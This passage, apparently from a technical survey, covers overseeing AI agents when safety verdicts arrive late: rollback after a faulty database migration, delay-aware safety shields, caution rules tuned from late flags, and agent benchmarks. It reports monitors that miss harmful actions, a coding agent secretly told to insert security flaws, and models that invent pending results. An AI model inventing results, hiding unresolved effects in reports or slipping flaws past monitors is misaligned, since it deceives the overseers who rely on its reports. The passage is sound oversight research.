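To identify what to stop, the system needs a record of what each action read and changed. Batch 45 depends on batch 40 if it used a customer table that batch 40 had altered, or if the same faulty script produced both. If the records leave out some of these links, conflicting changes can get through, as they did in 66 of 200 cases when Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately made the records too narrow. If the operator isn't sure what depends on batch 40, the agent should stop all later migration work.

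Containment comes before repair. The operator can stop customers' systems from reading the suspect records, hold back any dependent batches still in staging, and suspend the agent's write access. These measures are easy to reverse, which matters because about 19% of flags in the running example are false alarms. Containment can also be partial. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trading agent that rewrites its own trading rules. If the account loses too much, the agent keeps running, but each new rule needs human approval until a person resets the system.

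The next task is to undo the damage, starting with the latest dependent change. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that logs every action with a matching undo action, then runs the undo actions in reverse order, so a language model doesn't have to work out a repair in the middle of a failure. Undoing actions this way still needs care when other people have used the system since. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a whole file erased a colleague's later edit every time. Deleting a table the agent had created also erased a row somebody had added afterwards, even though the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. For the migration, restoring last night's backup could delete today's genuine payments. It is safer to change a record back only if it still contains the value the agent wrote, and to leave the others for a person.

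An agent restarted from a checkpoint can cause new harm. As Ding and colleagues explain, it may write a slightly different version of a request it has already sent, and the outside service may treat it as new. The agent could then make the same payment twice or reuse an approval that was valid only once. The system therefore needs to keep, outside the checkpoint, a log of every effect it has released, so that it can return the earlier result instead of sending the request again. Somebody may still have to check the outside service's records against the restored database.

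The report should list each affected action and its current state. Mohammadi and colleagues label effects as clean if the undo worked, leaked if an irreversible effect was not held back, and unresolved if the undo failed or left something behind. Reporting only that the rollback is complete would hide the leaked and unresolved effects, which are the ones that need a person's attention.

Finally, the operator has to recheck decisions based on the flagged batch, including those outside the database. The agent may have noted that the date conversion works or copied a wrong balance into a summary. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that such claims can be out of date after the system restores an earlier state. Marking them as withdrawn may not be enough. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five memory systems for agents, and none reliably kept withdrawn facts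 out of search results. Some of these facts led agents to unsafe actions even when the prompt explicitly forbade them. Querying the same memory again was not a real check, so the agent should compare important facts with the repaired database.

Approvals may need rechecking too. Zhang's system applies a rule change only if the file is exactly the same as when the agent proposed the change, so an old approval can't overwrite a newer correction. During five weeks in which the agent could apply its own changes, the operator removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added, typically after they had been in force for eight days. Removing a rule didn't reverse the trades it had already triggered.

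## Guaranteeing safety under a worst-case delay

The expected-value rules for acting and waiting allow a small chance of harm if the likely gain is large enough. For a few outcomes, such as destroying the only good copy of the customer records, an operator may want a guarantee that holds even under the worst-case delay. Under certain conditions, this guarantee can come from a shield, a program that checks each action before it runs and replaces any that could lead to a forbidden state.

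### A game against the environment

To build a shield, the designer lists the states the system can be in, marks the forbidden ones, and records which states could follow each action. The calculation treats the environment as an opponent. In each round the agent chooses an action, the environment chooses among the possible results, and the agent loses if the system ever enters a forbidden state. The calculation ignores probabilities, so a very unlikely result counts as much as a likely one.

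The calculation works backwards from the forbidden states. Let $N(x,a)$ be the set of states that can follow action $a$ in state $x$, and let $W_0$ be all the states that aren't forbidden. Then

$$W_{i+1} = \{x \in W_i : N(x,a) \subseteq W_i \text{ for some action } a\}.$$

Each pass removes the states in which every action could lead to a state already removed. When a pass removes nothing, the remaining set $W$ contains exactly the states from which the agent can stay safe forever. In state $x$ the shield allows

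$$A_0(x) = \{a : N(x,a) \subseteq W\}.$$

At least in the model, the environment can force a loss after any action outside this set, so the shield intervenes only when necessary.

### Shields for late observations

This shield needs the current state. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, built shields for observations that arrive up to $d$ steps late, using an algorithm that Chen and colleagues had developed for games under delay. The delayed shield works from the augmented state, with $x$ the last observed state and $a_1$ the oldest action since. It allows

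$$A_d(x;\, a_1, \dots, a_d) = \bigcap_{x' \in N(x,a_1)} A_{d-1}(x';\, a_2, \dots, a_d).$$

The shield for a delay of $d$ allows a new action only if the shield for a delay of $d-1$ would allow it in every state that the oldest unobserved action could have produced.

Writing out the whole delayed game would multiply the number of states by $|A|^d$. Chen and colleagues' algorithm instead solves the game for delays of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and shrinks it after each one. If an agent can't guarantee safety from a state with observations two steps old, it can't do so with observations three steps old, so the algorithm removes that state before solving for a delay of 3. If a combination of state and past actions leaves no safe action, the algorithm also forbids the earlier actions that lead there. The calculation can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

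Sometimes a shield can guarantee safety only if it records past actions. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends this work, gives an example with two actions in which repeating the last action is safe but switching may not be. A shield can protect the agent in this example if it records the last action, but not if it records only the observed state. The thesis also proves that a shield that stores only the last $m$ of $d$ actions can protect only states at least $d-m+1$ steps from a lost state.

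### A chain of harmful batches

Suppose the migration agent's undo log has room for four harmful batches, and a fifth makes the damage permanent. The state is the number of harmful batches in the live database, from 0 to 5, and 5 is forbidden. While the state is 0, migrating a batch either leaves it at 0 or starts a fault that moves it to 1. After that, every batch adds 1. The agent can stop at any step with immediate effect, but it sees each state $d$ steps late.

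In the worst case, a fault starts just after the last state the agent has seen. The agent then migrates $d+1$ harmful batches before it sees the first sign of it.

| Delay $d$ | Harmful batches before the agent stops | Can the operator undo them all? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 2 | yes |
| 2 | 3 | yes |
| 3 | 4 | yes |
| 4 | 5 | no |

An agent that works without pausing is therefore safe for delays of up to 3 steps. If the forbidden state is $n$ instead of 5, the limit is $d = n-2$.

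At longer delays the agent can still be safe if it works more slowly. If the last observed state was 0 and the agent has migrated $m$ batches since, the state could now be as high as $m$, so the shield allows another batch only if $m$ is at most 3. This caps pending batches at four, like the caps on pending actions described earlier. The agent then works at $4/(d+1)$ of its full speed, or 36% at a delay of 10.

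Because the agent can always stop, the guarantee in this example holds at every delay, and a longer delay only slows the work. Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* that every game of this kind has a decisive delay, and that an agent that can stay safe at that delay can stay safe at any. The decisive delay can be exponentially long in the size of the game, and deciding whether an agent can stay safe at every delay is PSPACE-complete, which means that no fast general method is known.

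If stopping isn't immediate, the extra steps before the agent stops count towards the limit, because observation and action delays add up. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) also counts the time the agent takes to choose an action as part of the delay. In the chain, the total delay must be at most 3 for an agent that never pauses.

Unreliable verdicts are a bigger problem. The monitor in the running example misses 17% of harmful batches, but in a worst-case game it may miss every one. The agent could then never migrate more than four batches in total without a more reliable audit. A limit on consecutive misses would restore the guarantee. If the monitor never misses a fault more than twice in a row, the agent could migrate two extra harmful batches, so the longest safe delay for continuous work falls from 3 to 1. According to *You May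 Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025), Chen and colleagues' work also covers out-of-order messages and a limited number of lost ones.

### Choosing the replacement action

When the agent proposes an unsafe action, several safe ones may be available. Cano Córdoba and colleagues compare two measures for choosing among them. A state's controllability is the longest delay at which the agent can stay safe starting from that state. Its robustness is the smallest number of steps from that state to an unsafe one. The shield hasn't yet received the present state, so it averages the chosen measure over all the states the system could be in and picks the allowed action with the highest average.

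Cano Córdoba proves that the two measures can differ by any amount. In the chain, a state of 4 is one step from disaster but tolerates any delay, because the agent can stop. The opposite happens if the environment picks one of two branches, and the action that is safe at the end of one branch is fatal at the end of the other. Even if the end is many steps away, the agent cannot guarantee safety if it has to choose before it sees which branch it is on.

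The two measures usually led to the same action in a gridworld where a robot collected treasures while avoiding a child who chased it at random. The figures are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps each. The thesis added a third design, a pre-shield, which gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from instead of replacing its choice.

| Delay | Treasures, robustness | Treasures, controllability | Treasures, pre-shield | Interventions, robustness | Interventions, controllability | Interventions, pre-shield |
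|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 | 90.9 | 85.0 | 117.4 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 33.9 | 36.0 | 107.5 | 95.9 | 150.4 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 31.8 | 34.6 | 114.1 | 106.9 | 160.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 27.5 | 30.2 | 122.0 | 122.7 | 182.2 |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collected at least a third fewer treasures, whichever shield it used, because it had to keep further away from the child's last known position. Robustness is the more practical measure for choosing replacements because a simple search of the game finds it, whereas controllability requires solving the game for every delay up to some maximum.

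### Tests in a driving simulator

Cano Córdoba and colleagues also shielded a deliberately reckless driver in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scenario, two cars approach a crossing without traffic lights, and the shield has to prevent a collision whatever the other car does. The model describes each car by its distance from the crossing in steps of 2 metres and its speed in steps of 1 metre per second, which gives about 1.1 million combinations. Each time step lasts half a second. To make up for the coarse model, the researchers assumed that cars accelerate faster and brake more weakly than they really do.

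Without delay, the shield braked continuously until the car was out of danger. With longer delays, it started braking earlier and switched on and off several times, because it planned for the worst case and the other car usually behaved less dangerously. In a second scenario, the shield protected pedestrians, who could move 1 metre per step. At a delay of three steps, a pedestrian could be 3 metres closer than the last observation showed, so the car again braked earlier.

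The shields prevented every collision in the tests. In the pedestrian scenario, rounding in the model occasionally caused the system to reach a state where the shield had no safe action available. No violation followed, but the guarantee didn't apply in those states.

The time needed to compute the shields rose steeply:

| Scenario | Delay 0 | Delay 1 | Delay 2 | Delay 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars | 1.5 s | 13 s | 48 s | 167 s |
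| Pedestrians | 0.8 s | 9 s | 34 s | 119 s |

These calculations run only once, before the car drives. But each of the last two added steps of delay multiplied the computation time by about 3.5, and at that rate the two-car shield would take well over a year to compute for a delay of 13 steps. A thirty-minute review of a coding agent would be a delay of about 64 steps.

### When results are random

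Worst-case shields can be too cautious to be useful when harm is always possible but rarely happens. A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if the best chance of avoiding harm after taking it is at least $\lambda$ times the best chance available from the current state. The thesis defines an agent as acting under a delay of $d$ if its choices don't depend on the last $d$ observations. This definition covers random environments, but the thesis's probabilistic shields assume no delay. For a known, fixed delay, a designer could in principle apply the same rule to the augmented state.

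Even without delay, the rule limits the risk of each decision but not the total risk. Suppose each batch has an independent 2% chance of being harmful and $\lambda$ is 0.95. Stopping is certain to avoid harm, while migrating one more batch and then stopping avoids it with probability 0.98, so the shield allows every batch. After 100 batches, the chance that none was harmful is 13%. Cano Córdoba constructs a case in which the overall chance of staying safe comes arbitrarily close to zero even though $\lambda$ is close to 1.

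Robots and vehicles often use safety filters that work with continuous quantities, such as speed, instead of a list of states. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* describes safety layers, which change a proposed action as little as possible to satisfy a set of constraints. Filters based on control barrier functions do the same to keep the system inside a safe region. Designers can adapt these filters to allow for old measurements. The survey recommends combining a filter with an agent that takes the delay into account. Of five families of methods, it rates only safe learning as having strong guarantees, but says these methods take more effort to build and can be overly conservative. It adds that most delay-aware learning is still supported by experiments, not by formal guarantees of stability.

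### Which software actions could have a shield

For a software agent, the hardest requirement to meet is usually the model, which must list every result an action could have. This is impossible for arbitrary shell commands. Listing the forbidden states is also impossible if harm depends on meaning, as with an email that misleads a customer.

The requirement is realistic for actions with few possible results, such as granting permissions, moving a release through fixed stages, spending from a budget or deleting backups. For example, a shield could stop the migration agent from deleting the old database until a full audit has cleared every batch. It would only need to track the number of uncleared batches and whether the old database still exists. The guarantee would cover the deletion but not whether the audit is correct.

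Existing tools can build some of these models. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the model of a gridworld automatically and computes the shield once, before training. A gridworld's code already contains every rule, but no such code exists for a company's whole network. The method in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a model from sampled transitions and builds a shield that is correct with a chosen level of confidence. If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the method has to assume a minimum probability for each one, so it can miss rarer transitions.

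Learned models also involve a trade-off between caution and usefulness. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that 99.2% of unshielded agents' episodes were unsafe in a test environment called Gravity. A shield built on a cautious estimate of the model eliminated unsafe episodes there, but the average reward fell from 30.35 to −2.56. In some other environments, shielded agents still had unsafe episodes.

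An operator could keep the models small by building one shield for each resource. Cano Córdoba similarly built a separate shield for each pedestrian near a self-parking car and let the car take only actions that every shield allowed. Nothing guarantees that such an action exists, but one always did in the tests because hard braking was safe at low speed.

The last requirement is a bound on the delay. An automated monitor may have one, but a human reviewer may not, because they could be asleep. If the true delay exceeds the bound, the proof no longer covers the shield's behaviour. Suppose the operator of the chain builds a shield for a delay of 3 steps, but observations arrive 10 steps late. The agent will migrate 11 harmful batches before it stops, 7 more than the operator can undo.

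The operator can avoid this by having the shield count unchecked batches instead of assuming a delay, and stop the agent after four, however late the verdicts are. This works only where stopping is quick and safe. Stopping isn't safe when an agent is halfway through moving a customer's account or has to revoke a leaked key, so for these tasks the operator needs a reliable bound on the delay before the agent starts.

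## Adjusting an agent's caution from late feedback

A verdict that comes too late to stop one action can still change how the agent handles later ones. If the migration agent learns that several of last week's batches were harmful, it can start leaving more batches to a person. This adjustment needs no model of the database or the monitor. But the agent keeps its old level of caution until the verdicts arrive, and then it may overcorrect.

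### Raising caution after a loss

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give a rule for adjusting caution that comes with a guarantee. In their system, an agent rates the usefulness of each available action, and several weaker models (the overseers) score the same actions. One action is a harmless default, such as leaving the batch for a person. The penalty $\Delta(a)$ of an action $a$ is the total difference between the overseers' scores for $a$ and their scores for the default. If $U(a)$ is the usefulness of $a$, the agent picks the action with the highest

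$$U(a) - \lambda_t\,\Delta(a),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the agent's caution at step $t$. Suppose the usefulness of writing a batch to the live database is 1 higher than that of leaving it, and the penalty for writing it is 0.5. The agent then writes the batch if its caution is below 2 and leaves it otherwise.

Each action has a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 (safe) and 1. Once the system observes it, the caution changes to

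$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target for the average loss and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a harmful action raises caution by 0.095 and a safe one lowers it by 0.005, so it takes nineteen safe actions to offset one harmful one. If verdicts are late, the system makes each change when the verdict arrives.

### What the rule guarantees

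Let $\bar\lambda$ be the highest caution the agent can need, meaning the level from which it always chooses the default. If every verdict arrives within $D$ steps, the average loss over steps 0 to $t$ is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + D + 1}{t+1}.$$

The proof uses the caution the agent would have if it already knew the loss from every action so far:

$$Z_{t+1} = \lambda_0 + \eta \sum_{r=0}^{t} (\ell_r - \alpha).$$

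Rearranging this shows that the average loss equals $\alpha + (Z_{t+1} - \lambda_0)/(\eta(t+1))$, so we only need an upper bound on $Z_{t+1}$. Let $h$ be the last step at which the agent's actual caution was below $\bar\lambda$. After step $h$ the agent chose only the default, so it caused no more losses. $\lambda_h$ already includes every verdict on actions before step $h-D$, so only the actions from step $h-D$ to step $h$ can add to it. There are at most $D+1$ of these, and each adds at most $\eta$, so $Z_{t+1}$ is at most $\bar\lambda + \eta(D+1)$. If the caution was never below $\bar\lambda$, there were no losses.

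In the example, $\bar\lambda = 2$, $\lambda_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.1$, so the first term in the numerator is 20.

| Longest delay $D$ | Bound after 1,000 steps | Steps until the bound falls to 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 2,100 |
| 100 | 0.171 | 12,100 |
| 1,000 | 1.071 | 102,100 |

The last bound after 1,000 steps is worthless, because the average loss can never exceed 1 anyway.

Multiplying the bound by the number of steps gives a limit on total losses of 5% of the steps, plus 21, plus $D$. A delay of 100 steps therefore adds at most 100 to this limit, however long the agent runs. Some loss from delay is unavoidable, since an agent that starts making a mistake can repeat it $D+1$ times before the first verdict changes its caution.

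The guarantee covers only the average, so it doesn't rule out a catastrophe. Even with a target of zero, the bound allows 21 harmful actions without delay and 121 with a delay of 100 steps, and any one of them could destroy the only good copy of the customer records. Overman and Bayati say the rule is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement checks on individual actions. For actions that could cause such a catastrophe, the operator still needs to hold the effect or use a shield.

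A long safe record can also make a later fault worse. Suppose 2% of batches are harmful and the target is 5%. Caution then falls by an average of $0.03\eta$ per step, or $300\eta$ over 10,000 steps. If a fault then makes every batch harmful, the agent needs about 337 bad verdicts to reach $\bar\lambda$, instead of 22 from its starting level. The operator can prevent this by never letting caution fall below its starting level. The bound still holds, because the floor can only make the agent more cautious. Overman and Bayati use a floor of zero in one experiment.

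### Missing and mistaken verdicts

The rule also works if the monitor sends only flags. The agent can lower its caution by $\eta\alpha$ after every action and raise it by $\eta$ when a flag arrives. The same proof gives the same bound, as long as a flag arrives within $D$ steps of every harmful action.

If the monitor misses harmful actions, the rule controls only the rate of flags, so the rate of harm can exceed the target. With a catch rate of 83% and no false flags, a target of 5% allows about 6% of actions to be harmful. If the monitor also reviews only a quarter of actions, about 24% can be harmful.

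When the operator chooses which actions to review at random, counting each reviewed loss four times corrects for the 25% coverage. The correction is right on average but noisy. For immediate feedback with random errors that average zero, Overman and Bayati show that the bound grows by

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{t+1}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures the size of the errors and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. Here $\sigma$ is at most 2, so with $\delta = 0.05$ the extra term is 0.155 after 1,000 steps and 0.015 after 100,000. Errors that lean in one direction, such as a monitor's misses, don't average out in this way, and can raise the average loss permanently.

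The guarantee also depends on the default being harmless and on the overseers noticing harmful actions. If the penalties for harmful actions are half as large, the agent may need twice as much caution to avoid those actions. If the overseers score a harmful action exactly like the default, no amount of caution prevents that action.

### Experiments with immediate feedback

Overman and Bayati tested the rule on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures with labels for ethical violations such as deception, theft and physical harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it, each checking for one kind of problem. The games have no harmless default action, so they used the action with the fewest violations as the default and counted only violations beyond that number. They ran each setting ten times for 100 steps.

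| Setting | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates ended fairly close to their targets, though they slightly exceeded the 5% target in both games. In the first game, a target of 15% reduced violations without a clear loss of reward. In the second, every target reduced the reward by more than a fifth.

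A second experiment used 300 real software issues. For about half of them, the researchers secretly told a coding agent to insert a security flaw into its most thorough solution. With a target of 10%, the system chose a flawed solution for 9.7% of issues, compared with 55.0% without oversight. But it solved 15.3% of the issues, down from 29.0% without oversight and above the 12.0% it solved when it always chose the least thorough solution.

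None of these experiments tested delayed feedback. In the MACHIAVELLI games, a delay of 100 steps would have made the rule useless, because the game would have ended before the first verdict could change anything. In another test, the chance of a hidden flaw rose from 20% to 80% at issue 100 and fell back at issue 200. The rule kept flawed choices to 6.1% in the risky period, against a target of 5%. If verdicts had come 100 issues late, the agent's caution would have started adjusting to the higher risk only after that period had ended.

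### Overshoot

Overman and Bayati use an example with only two actions to show that their bound can't be much tighter. The agent takes a harmful action whenever its caution is below $\bar\lambda$ and a safe one otherwise. With the numbers used above and no delay, its first 22 actions are harmful, and after that one in every twenty is.

With a delay of 100 steps, the agent starts with 122 harmful actions in a row. By then its caution is just above 2, but 100 bad verdicts have yet to arrive, and they raise it to 11.6. The agent then chooses the safe action for about 2,000 steps while its caution slowly falls. When its caution drops below 2 again, it takes another 106 harmful actions before enough verdicts arrive to stop it, and the cycle repeats. Harmful actions still average 5% over the long run, but they now occur in runs of more than 100.

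A smaller step size doesn't fix this, because the agent switches abruptly between always causing harm and never causing it. The smaller step only makes the first run longer. A cap on pending actions would shorten the runs.

If the rate of harm instead falls gradually as caution rises, a small enough step size does prevent the cycle. Let $x(t)$ be the difference between the agent's caution and the level at which the rate of harm equals the target. Suppose that each extra unit of caution lowers the rate of harm by $m$. On average, a verdict that arrives $d$ steps late then changes the difference as follows:

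$$x(t+1) = x(t) - k\,x(t-d), \qquad k = \eta m.$$

To see when the difference shrinks to zero, try solutions of the form $x(t) = z^t$. These require $k = z^d(1-z)$. The swings change from shrinking to growing when a solution has $|z| = 1$. Writing $z = e^{i\theta}$, the smallest positive $k$ for which this happens has $\theta = \pi/(2d+1)$, so the system is stable for positive values of

$$k < 2\cos\!\left(\frac{d\pi}{2d+1}\right).$$

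Avoiding overshoot altogether requires a smaller $k$. If the difference starts at a constant value, it never changes sign as long as $k$ is at most $d^d/(d+1)^{d+1}$.

| Delay $d$ | Stable if $k$ is below | No overshoot if $k$ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.035 |
| 64 | 0.024 | 0.0057 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.0037 |

For example, suppose $k = 0.2$ and the agent's caution starts 1 unit too high. Without delay, this error shrinks by a fifth at each step. With a delay of ten steps, the agent keeps lowering its caution in response to old verdicts until it is 1.6 units too low, and later swings grow larger. In practice the swings can't grow forever, because the rate of harm stays between 0 and 1, but they may never die out.

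An operator who tunes a threshold from late flags should therefore reduce the step size roughly in proportion to the delay. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $m = 0.5$, the system is stable only for delays of up to 30 steps. A setting that works well can start to cause swings just because reviewers slow down. At the edge of stability, each full swing takes $4d+2$ steps, or 258 steps for a delay of 64. If caution rises and falls with roughly this period, the delay is a more likely cause than real changes in risk.

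Recording the threshold that applied to each action also helps. Suppose the operator tightens the threshold after a flag, and twenty more flags then arrive on actions from before the change. Those flags don't show that the new threshold is too loose. Tightening it again for each one could make the agent too cautious, since the first change may already have fixed the problem. The operator should stop any continuing fault at once, but wait for verdicts on actions taken under the new threshold before changing it again.

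### A separate alarm

Constant adjustment can hide a worsening fault, because the rate of harm stays near the target while the agent declines more and more work. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, make a similar point about question-answering systems that keep adjusting their thresholds, and propose an alarm based on betting. Adapted to the migration, the alarm starts with a score $E_0 = 1$ and updates it after each verdict:

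$$E_t = E_{t-1}\,\bigl(1 + g_t(M_t - b)\bigr).$$

Here $M_t$ is 1 for a harmful batch and 0 for a good one, and $b$ is the highest acceptable rate of harm. The operator sets the stake $g_t$, between 0 and $1/b$, before seeing the result. If the chance of harm is at most $b$ at each step, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. With $b = 0.05$ and a stake of 5, two harmful batches at the start raise the score to 33, enough for an alarm at $\delta = 0.05$.

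Dubey and Huo replayed a small language model's answers to exam questions and changed the exam subject partway through. The alarm went off within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs where the change was harmful, and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change.

For late verdicts, the proof of the guarantee covers only one fixed system with independent errors and delays that don't depend on the outcomes. A monitor that clears good batches quickly and takes longer over bad ones violates the condition on delays. Its bad verdicts may then arrive together and cause a false alarm.

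### Learning when delays have no limit

Some verdicts can arrive arbitrarily late. An error in a customer's balance may come to light next week, or only when the customer closes the account years later. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, studied whether a learner can still find out which of several forecasters to trust with such delays. They wanted to predict the results of computations that are too large to run.

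An example with repeated flips of fair coins shows the difficulty. The first coin determines one outcome, the second determines the next ten, the third the next hundred, and so on. A forecaster must make all its predictions about a coin before learning how it landed. The best prediction is always a 50% chance of heads, which has a squared error of 0.25 every time. A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty has a squared error of either 0 or 1.

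The latest coin accounts for more than nine tenths of all predictions so far. If it lands heads, the gambler's average error is below 0.1 once all the coin's outcomes are known, so the gambler looks better than the best forecaster. If it lands tails, the gambler looks far worse. The ranking therefore keeps changing, however much data arrives.

A learner is consistent if its average regret shrinks to zero, where average regret is how much worse it does per prediction than the best forecaster available. No learner can be consistent here when compared with two gamblers, one who always predicts heads and one who always predicts tails. To match both, it would have to favor the correct outcome for every coin. Instead, infinitely often, it gets a coin wrong, repeats the mistake in every prediction about that coin, and falls behind one of the gamblers by at least 0.15 per prediction.

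If the migration agent misreads one date format and damages 65 batches before the first verdict arrives, the 65 harms are separate, but they are closer to one piece of evidence about the agent's judgment. Likewise, 65 good batches may all depend on one lucky guess.

Garrabrant and colleagues show that giving later predictions less weight can work for one pattern of delays but fail for another in which the number of repeats grows faster. Their algorithm, EvOp, instead compares forecasters on a small, independent set of predictions. For each pair of forecasters, it scores one prediction on which they clearly disagree, ignores all the others until the outcome is known, and then scores the next disagreement. Each coin counts at most once, so the first 1,111,111 predictions provide at most seven scores. EvOp follows the forecaster with the best worst-case score against its rivals, after a small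 adjustment for that forecaster's place in the list.

This restores convergence because a forecaster can no longer get credit many times for one lucky guess. Over the scored predictions, a forecaster that keeps clearly disagreeing with the best one falls steadily further behind it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that EvOp's predictions approach the best possible ones, provided that one of the forecasters already makes the best possible predictions and that the outcomes of those predictions eventually become known. They do not prove that EvOp will find the best available forecaster when that forecaster is good but falls short of the best possible predictions.

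Convergence can also be extremely slow. If each new score takes ten times as long as the last, ten scores may take billions of steps. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their own bounds as very weak and EvOp as impractical. Scoring fewer predictions is still useful for evaluating logs. With a fixed delay of 64 steps, 10,000 batches provide about 154 scores if each scored prediction is made after the previous one's result arrives. An operator comparing two models for predicting harmful batches should trust those scores more than a count that treats all 10,000 batches as independent.

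### Regret from late losses

If delays vary but most feedback arrives, the total delay is often more informative than the longest delay. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, point out that the total delay $d_{\text{tot}}$ equals the number of pending verdicts at each step, summed over all steps. An operator can therefore calculate the total delay from a log of pending actions.

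Qiu, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback*, study a learner that repeatedly chooses a setting, such as a level of caution, and later finds out how a small change to that setting would have affected the loss. They assume that the loss is a convex function of the setting, which means that its graph never curves downwards. Over $T$ steps, their October 2026 result bounds the regret against the best fixed setting in hindsight by roughly

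$$\sqrt{T + d_{\text{tot}}},$$

leaving out constants and very slowly growing factors. Over 10,000 steps, this is 100 without delay and about 1,000 if every verdict takes 100 steps. The average regret per step rises from 0.01 to 0.10, but it still shrinks as $T$ grows.

If the losses curve upwards strongly enough, the regret grows only in proportion to $\log T$ times the largest number of verdicts pending at once. One very late verdict then does little harm if the others are prompt. A cap on pending actions also limits the number of pending verdicts. Qiu and colleagues' algorithm adapts to losses with or without this strong curvature, and the kind of loss does not have to be specified in advance.

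A real agent rarely learns what would have happened under a different setting. If it declined a batch, for example, it gets no verdict on whether writing the batch would have done harm. Ryabchenko and colleagues also cover a learner that sees only the loss from the setting it chose. For a single setting, their bound is roughly $\sqrt{d_{\text{tot}}} + T^{3/4}$. Over 10,000 steps with a delay of 100, each term is about 1,000, so the limited information adds about as much to the bound as the delay does.

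In Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, the learner also has to deal with actions that change the state. Their November 2026 result covers $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. If $d_{\text{tot}}$ is now the total delay in episodes, the regret is at most about

$$H^{5/2}\sqrt{|S||A|K} + H^3\sqrt{d_{\text{tot}}},$$

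apart from logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with $K$ or the delay. The number of states doesn't multiply the delay term. This is possible because only the losses are late. The agent sees each state immediately, unlike in the earlier results on late state observations. The delays can be of any length, but they can't depend on what the agent does, so the result doesn't cover reviewers who take longer over actions that look suspicious.

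In all three papers, a loss that never arrives counts as if it were due when the run ends. A few such losses add little to the regret bound if the learner skips them. Suppose ten out of 10,000 losses never arrive, spread evenly over the run. They add about 50,000 to the total delay, and so up to about 220 to the regret bound. Ryabchenko and colleagues use a skipping rule that replaces the delay of each skipped loss with a constant, which reduces the 220 to about 10. Kulkarni and colleagues similarly skip episodes whose losses are very late, and each skipped episode adds at most $H$ to the regret.

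Skipping can't make up for a monitor that never reviews a fixed share of actions. If one loss in ten never arrives, the delay term is about $0.22T$ without skipping and $0.1T$ with it. Both grow in proportion to the number of steps $T$, so the bound on average regret never shrinks to zero. The learner may do better if the unreviewed actions resemble the reviewed ones, which the operator can ensure by choosing actions for review at random.

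## How language-model agents behave while a result is pending, and how to test them

An operator can build some of the rules for acting and waiting, such as a cap on pending actions, into ordinary software. But an LLM agent often decides for itself whether to continue while a result is pending, and it may not follow the rules. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test how agents handle late results, although nearly all of them delay tool outputs, not safety verdicts.

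### Acting before the result arrives

*AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 712 combinations of two or three unrelated tasks, all given at once. Each task needed several tool calls in a fixed order, such as comparing two files and then renaming one. After a call, the model was told that the result wasn't ready and had to wait or switch to another task. A combination counted as solved only if every task had the right calls and the right final state. GPT-4.1 did best, solving 38%. GPT-5 solved 31%, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B solved 1%.

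Shi and colleagues analysed sequences of calls and found that weaker models often made the next call in the same task immediately, even when it depended on the missing result. Some invented the values they were waiting for. A migration agent that did this might make up the outcome of a record comparison and write the batch. Shi and colleagues don't report how often the pattern occurred.

They also varied the delay for twelve of the models. All twelve did worse with a delay of two turns than with a random delay of zero or one. The table shows the share of combinations that five of these models solved.

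| Model | 0 or 1 turns | 1 or 2 turns | Always 2 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34.6% | 29.5% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.3% | 29.4% | 25.7% |
| Qwen-Max | 34.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 26.3% | 16.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 11.2% | 11.0% |

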